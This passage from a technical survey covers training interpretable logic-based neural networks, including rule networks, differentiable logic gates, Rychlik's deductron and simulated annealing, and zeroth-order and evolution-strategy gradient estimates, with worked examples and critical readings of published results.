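The first fraction measures how the output of the actual rules should change. The second estimates, from the soft network, which weights would change it. For example, suppose an "or" unit has one input, which is on, and a weight of 0.35. The right output is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. The weight rounds to 0, so the rules output 0 and the first fraction is −1. The soft output is 0.35, and its slope with respect to the weight is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.45 and then to 0.55, which rounds to 1. The rules now output 1, so the first fraction is zero and the weight stays at 0.55, whereas training the soft network alone would have kept raising it.

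The combined expression is not the gradient of either network's loss, and Wang and colleagues support it with experiments instead of a proof. In these, training with it converged faster and more steadily than training with three alternatives, including the straight-through estimator. On 13 data sets, RRL had an average rank of 2.77 among 12 methods. The average rank was 2.69 for XGBoost and 2.77 for LightGBM, two programs that add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, and 8.23 for C4.5.

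The rules averaged fewer than 13 conditions on 11 of the data sets, and 35 to 38 on the other two. One network predicted which bank customers would open a savings deposit after a phone call. Its rule with the largest weight selects married customers with a balance between −122.5 and 2,606.1 who have had fewer than five calls in this campaign and said yes in an earlier one.

### Letting training choose the operator

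RRL fixes in advance which units compute "and" and which compute "or", and its units cannot negate an input. In *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators*, Wei and Zhu (2024) introduce RNS, a network that learns which operator each unit uses and which inputs to negate. RNS represents true as 1 and false as −1, so "and" is the minimum of the connected inputs and "or" is the maximum. If two inputs to an "and" unit are false, the gradient is split equally between them. If the unit instead multiplied 0s and 1s, neither input would get any gradient, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the value of the other, which is zero.

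Wei and Zhu generated data from four known rules to see whether the networks would recover them. For "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃", RNS found "x₁ and not x₃" and "x₂ and not x₃", which together are equivalent to the original rule. RRL found "x₁", "x₂ and x₃" and "x₁ and x₂ and x₃". None of these holds when only x₂ is true or when all three inputs are false, so no choice of weights could give these two cases different answers, as the original rule does. A version of RRL with negated inputs also failed to tell them apart.

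On the 13 data sets that Wang and colleagues had used, RNS had the best average rank of 26 methods, at 1.77, with RRL second at 4.62. The differences in score are small, however, with normalized means of 0.857 for RNS, 0.851 for RRL and 0.847 for XGBoost. Many of the scores for older methods match Wang and colleagues' to the second decimal, so Wei and Zhu seem to have copied them, and not always correctly. For C4.5 and five other methods, Wei and Zhu give the same score on tic-tac-toe as on banknotes, while Wang and colleagues had reported different scores for tic-tac-toe. RNS scored 100 on both, so these errors do not affect its lead there, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a fraction of a point.

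### Penalising the number of conditions

An earlier network from Wang's group, the Multi-layer Logical Perceptron, has no weights in its last layer. Each class has an "or" unit, so the class applies if any of its rules holds. The resulting rule set is purely logical but can be very long. Bergamin, Confalonieri and Aiolli (2025), in *(Sometimes) Less is More*, tried to shorten it with an L0 penalty, which counts the nonzero weights. This count changes in jumps, so they attached a random gate to each input of a layer. Training adjusts the probability that each gate is open, and the penalty is the expected number of weights behind open gates, which changes smoothly.

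These are their macro-F1 scores on five of the seven data sets. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' individual F1 scores.

| Data set | F1 without penalty | F1 with penalty | Conditions without | Conditions with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.768 | 0.781 | 485 | 273 |
| Bank calls | 0.718 | 0.731 | 516 | 610 |
| Connect-4 | 0.586 | 0.580 | 7,687 | 2,303 |
| Letters | 0.810 | 0.655 | 7,335 | 1,779 |
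| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 43 | 43 |

The large reduction on Connect-4, a board game, probably came more from the shape of the network than from the penalty. Bergamin and colleagues chose the best network separately for each column. Without the penalty, it had three hidden layers of 256 units, and with the penalty it had one. They also report that, with the chosen network's training settings, the penalty changed rule length little except in the largest network. On letters, the shorter rules were clearly too short. 2,303 conditions are still far too many for anyone to follow.

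### Differentiable logic gates

A gate with two binary inputs has four possible input combinations and therefore $2^4 = 16$ possible truth tables. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) proposed making every unit one of these 16 gates and letting training choose which. As in RRL, the gates have soft versions. "A and B" becomes $AB$, "A or B" becomes $A+B-AB$, and "exactly one of A and B" becomes $A+B-2AB$. Each unit stores 16 numbers, which a function called softmax turns into positive shares that add up to 1. During training, the unit outputs the average of all 16 soft gates, weighted by these shares:

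$$y = \sum_{k=0}^{15} p_k \, g_k(A,B), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{w_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

After training, the unit keeps only the gate with the largest share. This is safe if that share is close to 1, but otherwise it can change the unit's answer. Suppose the shares are 0.40 for "and", 0.35 for "or" and 0.25 for "exactly one". For inputs of 1 and 0, the mixture outputs 0.6, but the unit keeps only "and", which outputs 0.

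Small gradients are a problem here too. The 16 gates form eight pairs of opposites, so a unit that gives them all equal shares outputs 0.5 whatever its inputs are, and passes no gradient back to earlier layers. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) describes a remedy in which the gates that copy one input start with larger shares.

In the original design, the wiring between units is random and never changes (*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, 2026). Yue and Jha (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, train the wiring as well. They alternate between training the gates with the wiring fixed and training the wiring with the gates fixed. In the wiring phase, each input to a gate is a softmax mixture of the units in the layer below. At the end, every gate keeps two inputs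 and one operation, the program simplifies the resulting formulas, and the network counts how many of them hold for each class.

On 20 classification tasks, these networks had an average rank of 2.3 among eight methods, compared with 3.9 for a version of the fixed-wiring design, 4.0 for random forests (averages of many decision trees) and 4.2 for ordinary neural networks. They did badly at recognising letters, with a balanced accuracy of 69.1 percent against 94.7 for the neural network. The random forests also seem to have been unusually weak, which makes these networks look better by comparison. The forests scored 33.6 percent on letters, while Wang and colleagues' random forest reached an F1 of 96.6 on what appears to be the same data. The comparison did not include modern boosted trees.

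Carrow, Erwin and colleagues, in *Neural Reasoning Networks*, object that a large network of logic gates is transparent only in a limited sense, since anyone can inspect it but nobody can take it in. Their own networks return to Łukasiewicz logic, with a weight on each input:

$$\text{and}(x,w) = \min\Big(1, \max\Big(0,\; \beta - \sum_j |w_j|\,(1-x_j)\Big)\Big)$$

The bias β is usually 1, and a negative weight negates its input. Because the inputs are summed, adding more of them does not shrink the slope for each one, although the slope is zero wherever clipping applies. A separate search chooses the wiring. On 22 data sets, accuracy was statistically similar to that of boosted trees. The weights can be any real numbers, so "and" only approximates logical conjunction. For example, a false input with a weight of 0.3 lowers the output by only 0.3.

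### Random rules with fitted weights

Most of these networks learn their conditions and the weights of their rules at the same time, so it is unclear which of the two a good score comes from. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) separates the two effects on 42 public data sets. It tests RRL and three other learners that use gradient descent. DR-Net learns a set of rules, RL-Net learns an ordered list in which the first rule that applies determines the prediction, and GradTree learns a single decision tree.

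They first froze the rules that each learner found and fitted new weights with logistic regression. They then replaced the rules with random ones of the same size and fitted the weights again. As a further control, they grew 30 completely random trees of depth 5, with up to 960 leaves in total, treated each leaf as a rule, and fitted the weights with logistic regression. The table gives macro-F1 in percent.

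| Learner | As published | Own rules, new weights | Random rules of the same size, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 67.00 | 71.34 | 66.26 |
| RL-Net | 63.53 | 66.64 | 52.49 |
| DR-Net | 57.89 | 59.49 | 51.16 |
| GradTree | 60.76 | 61.51 | 51.82 |

The random trees scored 72.24, higher than any of the four learners, even when the learners were given new weights. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that most of a rule learner's performance comes from how it weights its rules.

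The table supports the narrower claim that good weights can make up for the lack of a search if the rule set is allowed to be very long. The random trees were not matched in size to any learner, and among 960 random rules, some are bound to be useful. At equal size, the learners' own rules beat random ones by 5 to 14 points. For all four learners this advantage is larger than the gain from new weights, so the search for conditions contributed substantially to accuracy.

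The competition was also weak. Logistic regression on the original variables, with no rules, scored 73.72, and CART, an ordinary decision-tree program, scored 73.48, both higher than the random trees. RRL did much worse than in Wang and colleagues' tests, where it did about as well as boosted trees. Even after tuning, it scored 69.99 here, against 78.67 for XGBoost. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 units per layer, while Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez allowed at most 256.

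Searching matters more when there are many possible conditions. On Cora, a citation network with thousands of word variables, searching raised the accuracy of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's method from 45.0 to 70.6 percent with one way of encoding the data, and from 51.7 to 72.6 percent with another. A random combination of rare words almost never occurs in any document, so adjusting the weights of rules built from such combinations has little effect.

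The most important result for anyone who wants to read the rules is that a rule set can classify every case correctly without containing the rule that produced the data. This result comes from four artificial tasks in which each class was a known "and" of conditions. The method scored a perfect 100 both with and without the search, but some rule matched the true one exactly for 90 percent of the classes with the search and only 42 percent without it. In a smaller version, the shares were 46 and 8 percent.

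### FLARE

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used these findings to design FLARE, short for Fuzzy Learned-Antecedent Rule Evidence. It divides each numerical variable into overlapping labels such as "young" and "middle-aged", and a value near a border belongs partly to both. A rule has one to three conditions, and its truth $T_r(x)$ is the product of their truth values. The score for class $c$ is

$$s_c(x) = b_c + \sum_r w_{rc}\, T_r(x)$$

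where $b_c$ is a starting value and $w_{rc}$ is the number of points, positive or negative, that rule $r$ gives to the class. The class with the highest score wins.

Most of the rules have only one condition, so they have no long product that could shrink the gradient. In a longer rule, a training case that makes two conditions false produces no gradient for that rule. If this happens with every training case, FLARE replaces the rule with a random one.

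FLARE chooses its conditions by gradient grafting, but the choice of estimator seems to matter less for FLARE than for RRL. Replacing grafting with a straight-through estimator made no significant difference to FLARE, while the same change lowered RRL's score from 66.84 to 31.10. A likely reason is that FLARE's rules are short. Training FLARE entirely in soft form and choosing the conditions at the end lowered its score by about 8 points, which supports Wang and colleagues' decision to measure the error on the discrete rules.

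The standard version averages eight models with 120 rules each, and merging duplicates leaves about 269 different rules. Averaging helped most, adding 2.4 points. Allowing 20 rules with two conditions added 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. A smaller version is a single model with about 33 rules.

The second benchmark in this table, TabArena, contains 38 tasks, and the AUC figures cover the 30 that have two classes.

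| Method | Macro-F1, 42 data sets | AUC, TabArena |
|---|---|---|
| RRL | 69.99 | 0.767 |
| Logistic regression | 73.72 | 0.817 |
| FLARE, small version | 74.00 | 0.794 |
| FLARE | 77.67 | 0.825 |
| Random forest | 77.80 | 0.828 |
| XGBoost | 78.67 | 0.842 |
| CatBoost | 78.78 | 0.850 |

FLARE is well ahead of the other rule learners and about level with random forests. It is a point behind the boosted trees on the first benchmark, but on TabArena it lost to CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, on all 38 tasks. The small version, which is short enough that a person might read it, is about as good as logistic regression on the first benchmark and worse on TabArena.

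### Reading a sum of many rules

FLARE's rules are the model itself, so their fidelity is perfect, but no single rule determines a prediction. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez print all 35 rules of a small model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Positive points count towards the lower income. One test case is a 27-year-old woman with a master's degree who has never married and works 40 hours a week. Her score starts at −1.13. Living outside a family adds 1.79, being young adds about 1.04, and her education subtracts 0.73. Four other rules together add about 1.4, and the remaining 28, none of which is more than 10 percent true of her, add another 0.47. The total is 2.85, so the model predicts the lower income.

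Each step is easy to check, but some rules are strange on their own. "Capital gain is high" adds 3.42 points towards the lower income, while "capital gain is very high" subtracts 3.94. Another rule applies only to people from Scotland with little education and a fairly high capital gain.

One way to shorten the explanation of a decision is to give only its most important rules. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez counted only the ten largest contributions to each decision, macro-F1 fell by 1 point on average, and by 2.4 points on data with more than two classes. With five, it fell by 3.2 points. They do not report how often the shortened sum gave a different answer from the full one, which someone relying on a five-rule explanation would need to know.

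They also tried letting each rule give points to only one class, as a traditional if-then rule does. On the data sets with more than two classes, this lowered accuracy by 5 to 28 percentage points. Much of FLARE's accuracy on such data therefore depends on rules that count for some classes and against others, which also makes them harder to read than ordinary if-then rules.

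## The deductron: finding logical weights by simulated annealing

Leandro and the designers of the rule networks keep gradient descent and work around the missing slope. Another method needs no slope. It allows only the weights −1, 0 and 1 from the start and searches among them by trial. The mathematician Marek Rychlik used this method in *Deductron* (2020), with a recurrent network small enough to check by hand. He wrote an ordinary program for a task and rewrote it as a network before trying to find such a network by training. The hand-built network is a correct solution with which the learned weights can be compared.

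### A script that needs memory

The task is to read a script with two letters, X and O, when only the upper half of each letter is visible, so an X looks like ∨ and an O looks like ∧. The image is three pixels high, and each column has at most one dark pixel. An X is a stroke that goes top, middle, bottom, middle, top, and an O is one that goes bottom, middle, top, middle, bottom. Neighbouring copies of the same letter share a column.

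In the middle of a long run, XXX and OOO look the same, because the stroke keeps going down and up in both. They differ only at the start, where a run of Xs begins at the top and a run of Os at the bottom, so the reader has to remember the starting position for as long as the run lasts.

Rychlik's program looks at two neighbouring columns at a time. Let b, m and t be the bottom, middle and top pixels of the earlier column, and b′, m′ and t′ those of the later one. The program has two bits of memory, "in X" and "in O", and goes through five steps for each pair of columns:

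1. An X starts if t′ and not m and not t.
2. An O starts if b′ and not m and not b.
3. If an X starts, set "in X" to 1 and "in O" to 0. If an O starts, do the opposite.
4. Output X if b′ and "in X".
5. Output O if t′ and "in O".

The first test works because in the middle of a letter the stroke never jumps to the top from the bottom or from a blank column.

### From program to weights

A unit in this network outputs 1 if its total is 0 or less, and 0 if its total is 1 or more, which is the reverse of an ordinary threshold unit. This lets the total count failed conditions. Step 1 becomes m + t + (1 − t′), where each term is 1 if one of the three conditions fails, so the unit outputs 1 only if all three hold. A weight of 1 means that the pixel must be off, a weight of −1 means that it must be on, and the bias equals the number of −1s. (One lemma in the paper has the two meanings the wrong way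 round.)

The "if" in step 3 becomes a gate. Each memory cell z has one unit u that sets it and another unit v that clears it:

$$z \leftarrow (1-u)(1-v)\,z + u$$

If u and v are both 0, the cell keeps its value. If u is 1, the cell becomes 1, and if only v is 1, it becomes 0.

Output units see the memory cells but not the pixels, so steps 4 and 5 need two more cells, which record that the stroke has just reached the bottom or the top. The first layer then looks like this:

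| Unit | b | m | t | b′ | m′ | t′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets "in X" and clears "in O" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sets "in O" and clears "in X" | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sets "at bottom" | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clears "at bottom" | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sets "at top" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Clears "at top" | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

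The first two rows appear twice in the actual network, because each cell has its own pair of units. The output unit for X has weights of −1 on "in X" and "at bottom" and a bias of 2, so it requires both. Rychlik called this three-layer design the deductron because its middle layer can make simple deductions.

Rychlik knew of no other non-trivial network made by translating a program. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a more recent exercise of this kind. The solver is given the tables of a state machine with 5 to 14 states and must write the weights of a recurrent ReLU network that matches the machine to within 10⁻⁷ on every input word. Most submitted networks came with a bound on the rounding error for all inputs instead of a test run.

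### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing takes its name from the slow cooling of metal. It treats the loss as an energy E and uses a temperature T, which starts high and falls. For the deductron, the procedure is:

1. Choose random weights from −1, 0 and 1, and random biases from 0 to 5.
2. Pick one weight or bias at random and replace it with a random allowed value.
3. Run the network on the whole training sample and measure the change in energy, dE.
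4. If the energy has not risen, keep the change. If it has risen, keep the change with probability $e^{-dE/T}$, and otherwise undo it.
5. Lower T slightly and go back to step 2.

A change that makes one more output wrong raises the energy by about 1 once the units behave like switches. At T = 1 the program would accept such a change 37 percent of the time, at T = 0.25 about 2 percent of the time, and at T = 0.1 about once in 22,000 trials. The search can therefore leave a poor solution early on, even if every single change from it makes things worse, but later it rarely accepts such changes.

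Rychlik's energy is the sum of the squared errors over all columns and both outputs. The schedule uses β = 1/T, which rises from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.00001, for a total of about a million trials. β also controls the activation function:

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(a-0.5)}}$$

When β is 0, every unit outputs 0.5 whatever its input. As β rises, the units act more like on-off switches, so the search begins with a smooth problem that gradually becomes the logical one. After 8,192 rejected changes in a row, the code in the preprint of *Deductron* (Rychlik, 2018) returns to the best weights it has found.

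The training sample was a single message, XOOXXO, which is 30 columns wide and gives 29 pairs of columns. The energy began at 14.5, its value when all 58 outputs are 0.5, and ended at about 0.001, so every output was right. Rychlik estimates that there are about 3 × 10³⁴ possible networks with four memory cells. The published run used three cells, which gives 42 weights, 8 biases and about 2 × 10²⁶ possible networks. Searches took minutes at most, but repeated searches found only two perfect solutions.

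Rychlik also tried to make the search produce readable units by tying each bias to the number of −1s in its row, so that every unit would be a conjunction. This made the search significantly less successful. The restriction may have ruled out intermediate networks that the search passes through, or it may have ruled out many of the solutions, since the published solution violates it in four of its six first-layer units.

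### Reading the learned weights

Any row of these weights can be read by comparing its bias with the number of −1s. If the two are equal, no condition may fail, and the unit is a conjunction. If the bias is higher, the total can never reach 0, and the unit is always false. If the bias is lower by some number d, up to d conditions may fail, which makes the unit an M-of-N rule. Three rows from Rychlik's runs show the possibilities (the weights are in the order b, m, t, b′, m′, t′):

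- 0, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0 with bias 1 is the conjunction "b′ and not m and not m′".
- 1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 with bias 3 is always false, because the total is never below 2.
- 0, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1 with bias 1 outputs 1 when at least 4 of "not m", "t", "not b′", "not m′" and "t′" hold.

Rychlik describes the last row as a disjunction of conjunctions. This is correct but longer, because it takes five clauses of four conditions each.

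The same method gives a reading of the whole published decoder:

| Unit | Weights | Bias | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets cell 1 | 0, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0 | 1 | b′ and not m and not m′ |
| Clears cell 1 | −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1 | 2 | b and t′ and not m and not m′ |
| Sets cell 2 | −1, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | b or t or not b′ |
| Clears cell 2 | 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0 | 0 | b′ or m′ or not b |
| Sets cell 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1 | 0 | at least 3 of: not b, not m, m′, not t′ |
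| Clears cell 3 | 1, 0, −1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 | at least 3 of: not b, t, not b′, m′, t′ |

The network outputs X when cell 3 is on and the other two are off, and O when cells 1 and 2 are on and cell 3 is off. Cell 1, the long-term memory, means "in O". It switches on when the stroke arrives at the bottom from the top or from a blank, which is how an O begins.

Cell 1 switches off only when the stroke jumps straight from the bottom to the top, as it does when an X directly follows an O. If a blank column separates the two letters, the cell stays on and the network reads "OX" as "OOO". The hand-written program reads this message correctly. The training sample has blanks only at its two ends, so the network could not have learned from it how to handle a blank between letters. The network also makes an error when an X stays at the bottom for two columns, because the unit that sets cell 1 responds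 as if an O had started.

Rychlik reports that the learned weights correctly decoded a longer message of about 500 columns with stretched letters. This is hard to reconcile with the published weights, unless the message contained neither of these patterns or the test used weights from another run. Rychlik says that only some runs gave a decoder logically equivalent to the hand-built one. The preprint prints two more decoders with whole-number weights. According to comments in the code, one works only on the long sample it was trained on, and the other fails on a short message with a blank between X and O. So none of the three published whole-number decoders produced by training is equivalent to the original program.

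Still, a reader can find the fault in the published decoder, and the rule that causes it, in a few minutes. One could repair the fault by removing the condition "b" from the unit that clears cell 1 and lowering that unit's bias to 1, so that a jump to the top from a blank column would also count as the start of an X.

### The same network trained by gradient descent

Rychlik also trained deductrons with ordinary real-valued weights, using backpropagation and Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. The training data were the original 29 pairs of columns and 518 more from a stretched message. According to the code comments, the network decodes all three test samples, including the short one with the blank, so it did better than the published whole-number decoders. However, it had far more training data than the decoder that learned from XOOXXO alone.

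Rychlik gives no logical reading of the network's weights, and rounding would not provide one. The unit that sets the first memory cell has weights of 3.73, −1.17, 2.82, −0.77, 1.71 and 4.00 and a bias of 3.66. Its signal never exceeds 0.15, whatever the pixels are, so rounding it at 0.5 would suggest that the unit does nothing. But the output unit for X multiplies that cell's value by −55.81, so a value of 0.15 changes the total by about 8.

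*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies the hidden states instead. It treats the hidden values after each input sequence as a state, records which state each further symbol leads to, and merges states that have become indistinguishable in the network. This can produce a finite automaton, but it doesn't explain how the weights implement it.

*SAGRAD* (2025) combines annealing with gradient training. It uses mild annealing to choose the starting weights, trains with a gradient method, and switches to more intensive annealing if training gets stuck. The trained network has ordinary real-valued weights, so the annealing doesn't make it easier to read as rules.

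### Bonsai networks

The programmer Casey Primozic tried to train readable recurrent networks with backpropagation by changing the activation function, penalising connections and pruning what was left. Primozic calls the results bonsai networks.

The activation function in *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* changes direction twice. With −1 for false and 1 for true, it gives −1 for totals of −3 or less, 1 for a total of −1, −1 for a total of 1, and 1 for totals of 3 or more. A single neuron can therefore compute "exactly one of x and y", which a threshold unit cannot. With weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1, the total is 1 if both inputs are true, −1 if one is, and −3 if neither is, so the outputs are −1, 1 and −1. A brute-force search over whole-number weights found exact solutions for 224 of the 256 possible functions of three inputs. However, the activation function's slope changes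 sign, so gradient descent can get stuck.

The penalty is nearly the same for every weight larger than about 0.1, so it comes close to counting the connections. Ordinary L1 had worked badly because logic gates in these networks often need weights above 1, which L1 penalises most. After training, a program removes as many of the smallest weights as it can without changing the network's answers on tens of thousands of random inputs. It then rounds the remaining weights as coarsely as the same test allows and deletes every neuron that no longer affects the output. Most networks lost over 90 percent of their weights. The smallest graphs came from training long after the answers were right, because the number of connections could stay level for thousands of steps and then suddenly fall.

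Some of the results are short programs. One network had to output −1, −1, 1 over and over, and Primozic expected it to pass a signal around a ring of three states. It used two bits instead:

- The new first bit is 1 if the two old bits are equal.
- The new second bit is the opposite of the old first bit.
- The output is the old second bit.

Starting from true and false, this gives false, false, true and then returns to the start.

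Other networks found solutions that used graded values instead of logic. One that checked whether brackets balance kept a running count in steps of 0.04, using the part of the activation function between its switching points. Another, without recurrence, learned to add 8-bit numbers with 422 weights and biases, but it did not use the logic gates of an ordinary adder. Its first-layer weights roughly doubled from one binary digit to the next, which combined both numbers into a single graded quantity. The activation function then turned that quantity into waves that rose and fell with the digits of the sum. Evidently, an activation function suited to logic doesn't prevent gradient descent from finding a graded solution.

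The method also reached its limits quickly. Primozic could explain only half of a network that switched between four logic gates on command, and a network meant to imitate a tiny processor never learned the task.

When a reader suggested replacing backpropagation with evolutionary search, Primozic described an earlier attempt to find the weights for single logic gates with Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints. Z3 ran for hours without finding any, although Primozic thought inexperience with such tools was probably to blame. Primozic had also hoped for networks with only whole-number weights. Many individual neurons developed them unprompted, but whole networks did so only in very simple cases. The brute-force search succeeded because a single neuron with three inputs has only four numbers to set. Rychlik's deductron has 50, which is too many to try every combination,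 so annealing becomes useful.

### State machines with proofs

In November 2026, two papers went further and proved that networks like these can be right on inputs of any length. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) trains a small recurrent network to read, write and move on a grid of symbols. The training data include every action of an expert program but not its internal state. In one version of the network, each symbol has a table of probabilities for moving from one hidden state to another. Keeping only the most probable entry in each column turns the trained network into a finite-state machine, and the paper proves that the resulting machines add and multiply binary numbers without error. Another network, with 4,335 parameters, learned from 75 examples to run arbitrary programs for a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer.

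The step-by-step data probably account for much of this success. Rychlik's sample was similar, since it gave the right output for every column. The proofs apply directly to the extracted machines. To extend them to the trained networks, Papazov and colleagues need further assumptions, which they support with experiments.

The difference between the deductron's soft network and its logical version matters because the soft network's memory cells leak. The hand-built decoder in Rychlik's code uses β = 10, at which a unit with a total of 1 outputs about 0.007 instead of 0. During an unbroken run of Xs, the cell for "in X" moves halfway from 1 to 0.5 in about 100 columns, and at 0.5 it would no longer show which letter the run began with. The memory lasts indefinitely only with a true step function.

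A network can avoid such leaks if its dynamics correct small errors. In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) trained a recurrent network with two hidden units to add binary numbers, using a special penalty and as few as 16 example sums. The possible hidden states fall into separate regions, and each step moves every point in a region into the interior of the correct next region, so small errors cannot build up. Anselmi proved that the addition is exact for numbers of any length, although the proof for two hidden units uses weights that Anselmi simplified by hand after training.

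## Numerical gradients for units that have no useful derivative

Simulated annealing uses each trial only to decide whether to keep one change. A numerical gradient also uses the size of the change in error, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow even when the units have no useful derivative. However, computing it can take an enormous number of runs.

### Forward and central differences

A forward difference subtracts the loss at w from the loss at w + h and divides by h. A central difference subtracts the loss at w − h from the loss at w + h and divides by 2h. For the loss w³ at w = 1, where the true slope is 3, a step of 0.1 gives 3.31 with the forward difference and 3.01 with the central one. For n weights, forward differences take n + 1 runs of the network over the training examples, and central differences take 2n. Central differences therefore take 100 runs per training step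 for the 50 numbers in Rychlik's deductron and 28 billion for a model with 14 billion weights.

With a threshold unit, the main concern is whether the step is large enough to reach a jump. Suppose a unit with inputs a and b, weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 0.8 is supposed to compute "a and b". It outputs 1 if either input is 1, so it gets two of the four possible inputs wrong. The number of errors depends on the threshold as follows:

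| Threshold | The unit computes | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | always 1 | 3 |
| above 0, up to 1 | a or b | 2 |
| above 1, up to 2 | a and b | 0 |
| above 2 | always 0 | 1 |

The exact slope at a threshold of 0.8 is zero. A central difference with a step of 0.001 is also zero, because thresholds of 0.799 and 0.801 both give two errors. With a step of 0.3, the program tries 1.1, which gives no errors, and 0.5, which gives two. The estimated slope is (0 − 2)/0.6, or about −3.3, so raising the threshold reduces the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent raises the threshold to 1.13, and the unit then computes "a and b". The next estimate is again −3.3, because 0.83 still gives two errors, so the threshold rises to 1.47. Both trial values then give no errors, and the threshold stops changing.

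### Changing every weight at once

In 1992 James Spall proposed simultaneous perturbation, which needs only two runs however many weights there are. The program draws a random sign $\Delta_i$, either 1 or −1, for every weight, changes all the weights together, and estimates each slope as

$$g_i = \frac{L(w+h\Delta) - L(w-h\Delta)}{2h\,\Delta_i}$$

Suppose two weights have true slopes of 3 and 1. If the two random signs match, the loss changes at a rate of 4, and the method estimates both slopes as 4. If the signs differ, the estimates are 2 and −2. The estimates average to the true slopes, but half of the draws push the second weight in the wrong direction.

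This noise grows with the number of weights. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate it for random directions drawn from a normal distribution, assuming that the loss is roughly linear nearby. With d weights and N directions, the average squared error of the estimate is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights would need nearly 17 million directions to make the error as small as the gradient. Singhal, Cheung and colleagues, in *How to Guess a Gradient*, report a cosine similarity of 0.0003 between one random direction and the true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means unrelated. Passing the random guess through the next layer's weights raised this to 0.030. *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle* reports that one such method needs √d times as many steps as its gradient-based counterpart, or 1,000 times as many for a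 million weights.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, make many randomly changed copies of a network and move the weights towards the copies that did best. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, explain why this works without derivatives. If v is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and s is the width of the noise, the method follows the gradient of a smoothed loss:

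$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(w+sv)\big], \qquad \nabla J(w) = \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[v\,L(w+sv)\big]$$

The smoothed loss J is the average loss of the changed copies, and it has a slope everywhere even if L is a step function. The second formula contains no derivative of L, so the program can estimate its value by drawing values of v, measuring the loss for each and averaging.

In the threshold example, noise with a width of 0.3 moves the threshold from 0.8 past 1 about a quarter of the time, so the smoothed loss is about 1.5 errors instead of 2. Its slope is the sum of the jumps in the loss, each multiplied by the density of the noise at that point. The jump at 1 removes two errors, and the noise density there is 1.065, so it contributes −2.13. The jump at 0 adds a little, which brings the slope to −2.17. With a step size of 0.1, as before, gradient descent raises the threshold to 1.02,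 just past the jump at 1.

Noise that is too narrow fails in the same way as a step that is too small. With a width of 0.03, the slope is about −0.000000006. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for losses that are smooth near the current weights, the method approaches ordinary gradient descent if the noise shrinks fast enough. For a threshold unit, the ordinary gradient is zero. In a wide layer, however, small changes add up. If a unit has 100 active inputs and each weight receives noise of width 0.03, the unit's total typically shifts by about 0.3.

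Smoothing also favours settings that tolerate small changes. In the example, every threshold above 1 and up to 2 gives no errors, but the smoothed loss is lowest at about 1.56, well away from both jumps. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 experiment in which networks with 167,000 weights tolerated changes to those weights better when trained with evolution strategies than with finite differences.

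### Models with billions of weights

Earlier experiments with evolution strategies had adjusted at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues used them to adjust every weight of language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, using only 30 changed copies of the model per step. The models were trained on Countdown, a task that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Its middle column gives the best result from three versions of reinforcement learning, the usual method for this kind of training.

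| Model | Before | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

By Kaya and Hashemi's formula, an estimate from 30 directions in a space of billions of dimensions should be almost all noise. The noise may do little harm because most directions barely affect the answers of a model that has already been trained.

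EGGROLL, a method by Sarkar and colleagues, makes larger populations practical by using fewer random numbers. Changing a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights normally requires nearly 17 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL needs only 8,192, because it multiplies a random column by a random row. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that this increases the squared sampling error by only 0.098 percent. After 12 hours of training with EGGROLL on 32 processors, a model with 14 billion weights improved from 13 to 30 percent on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition. Kaya and Hashemi then halved the number of runs per direction by comparing each copy with the average of the others. In the same training time, this added 7.9 percentage points to another 14-billion-weight model's score on a set of school arithmetic problems.

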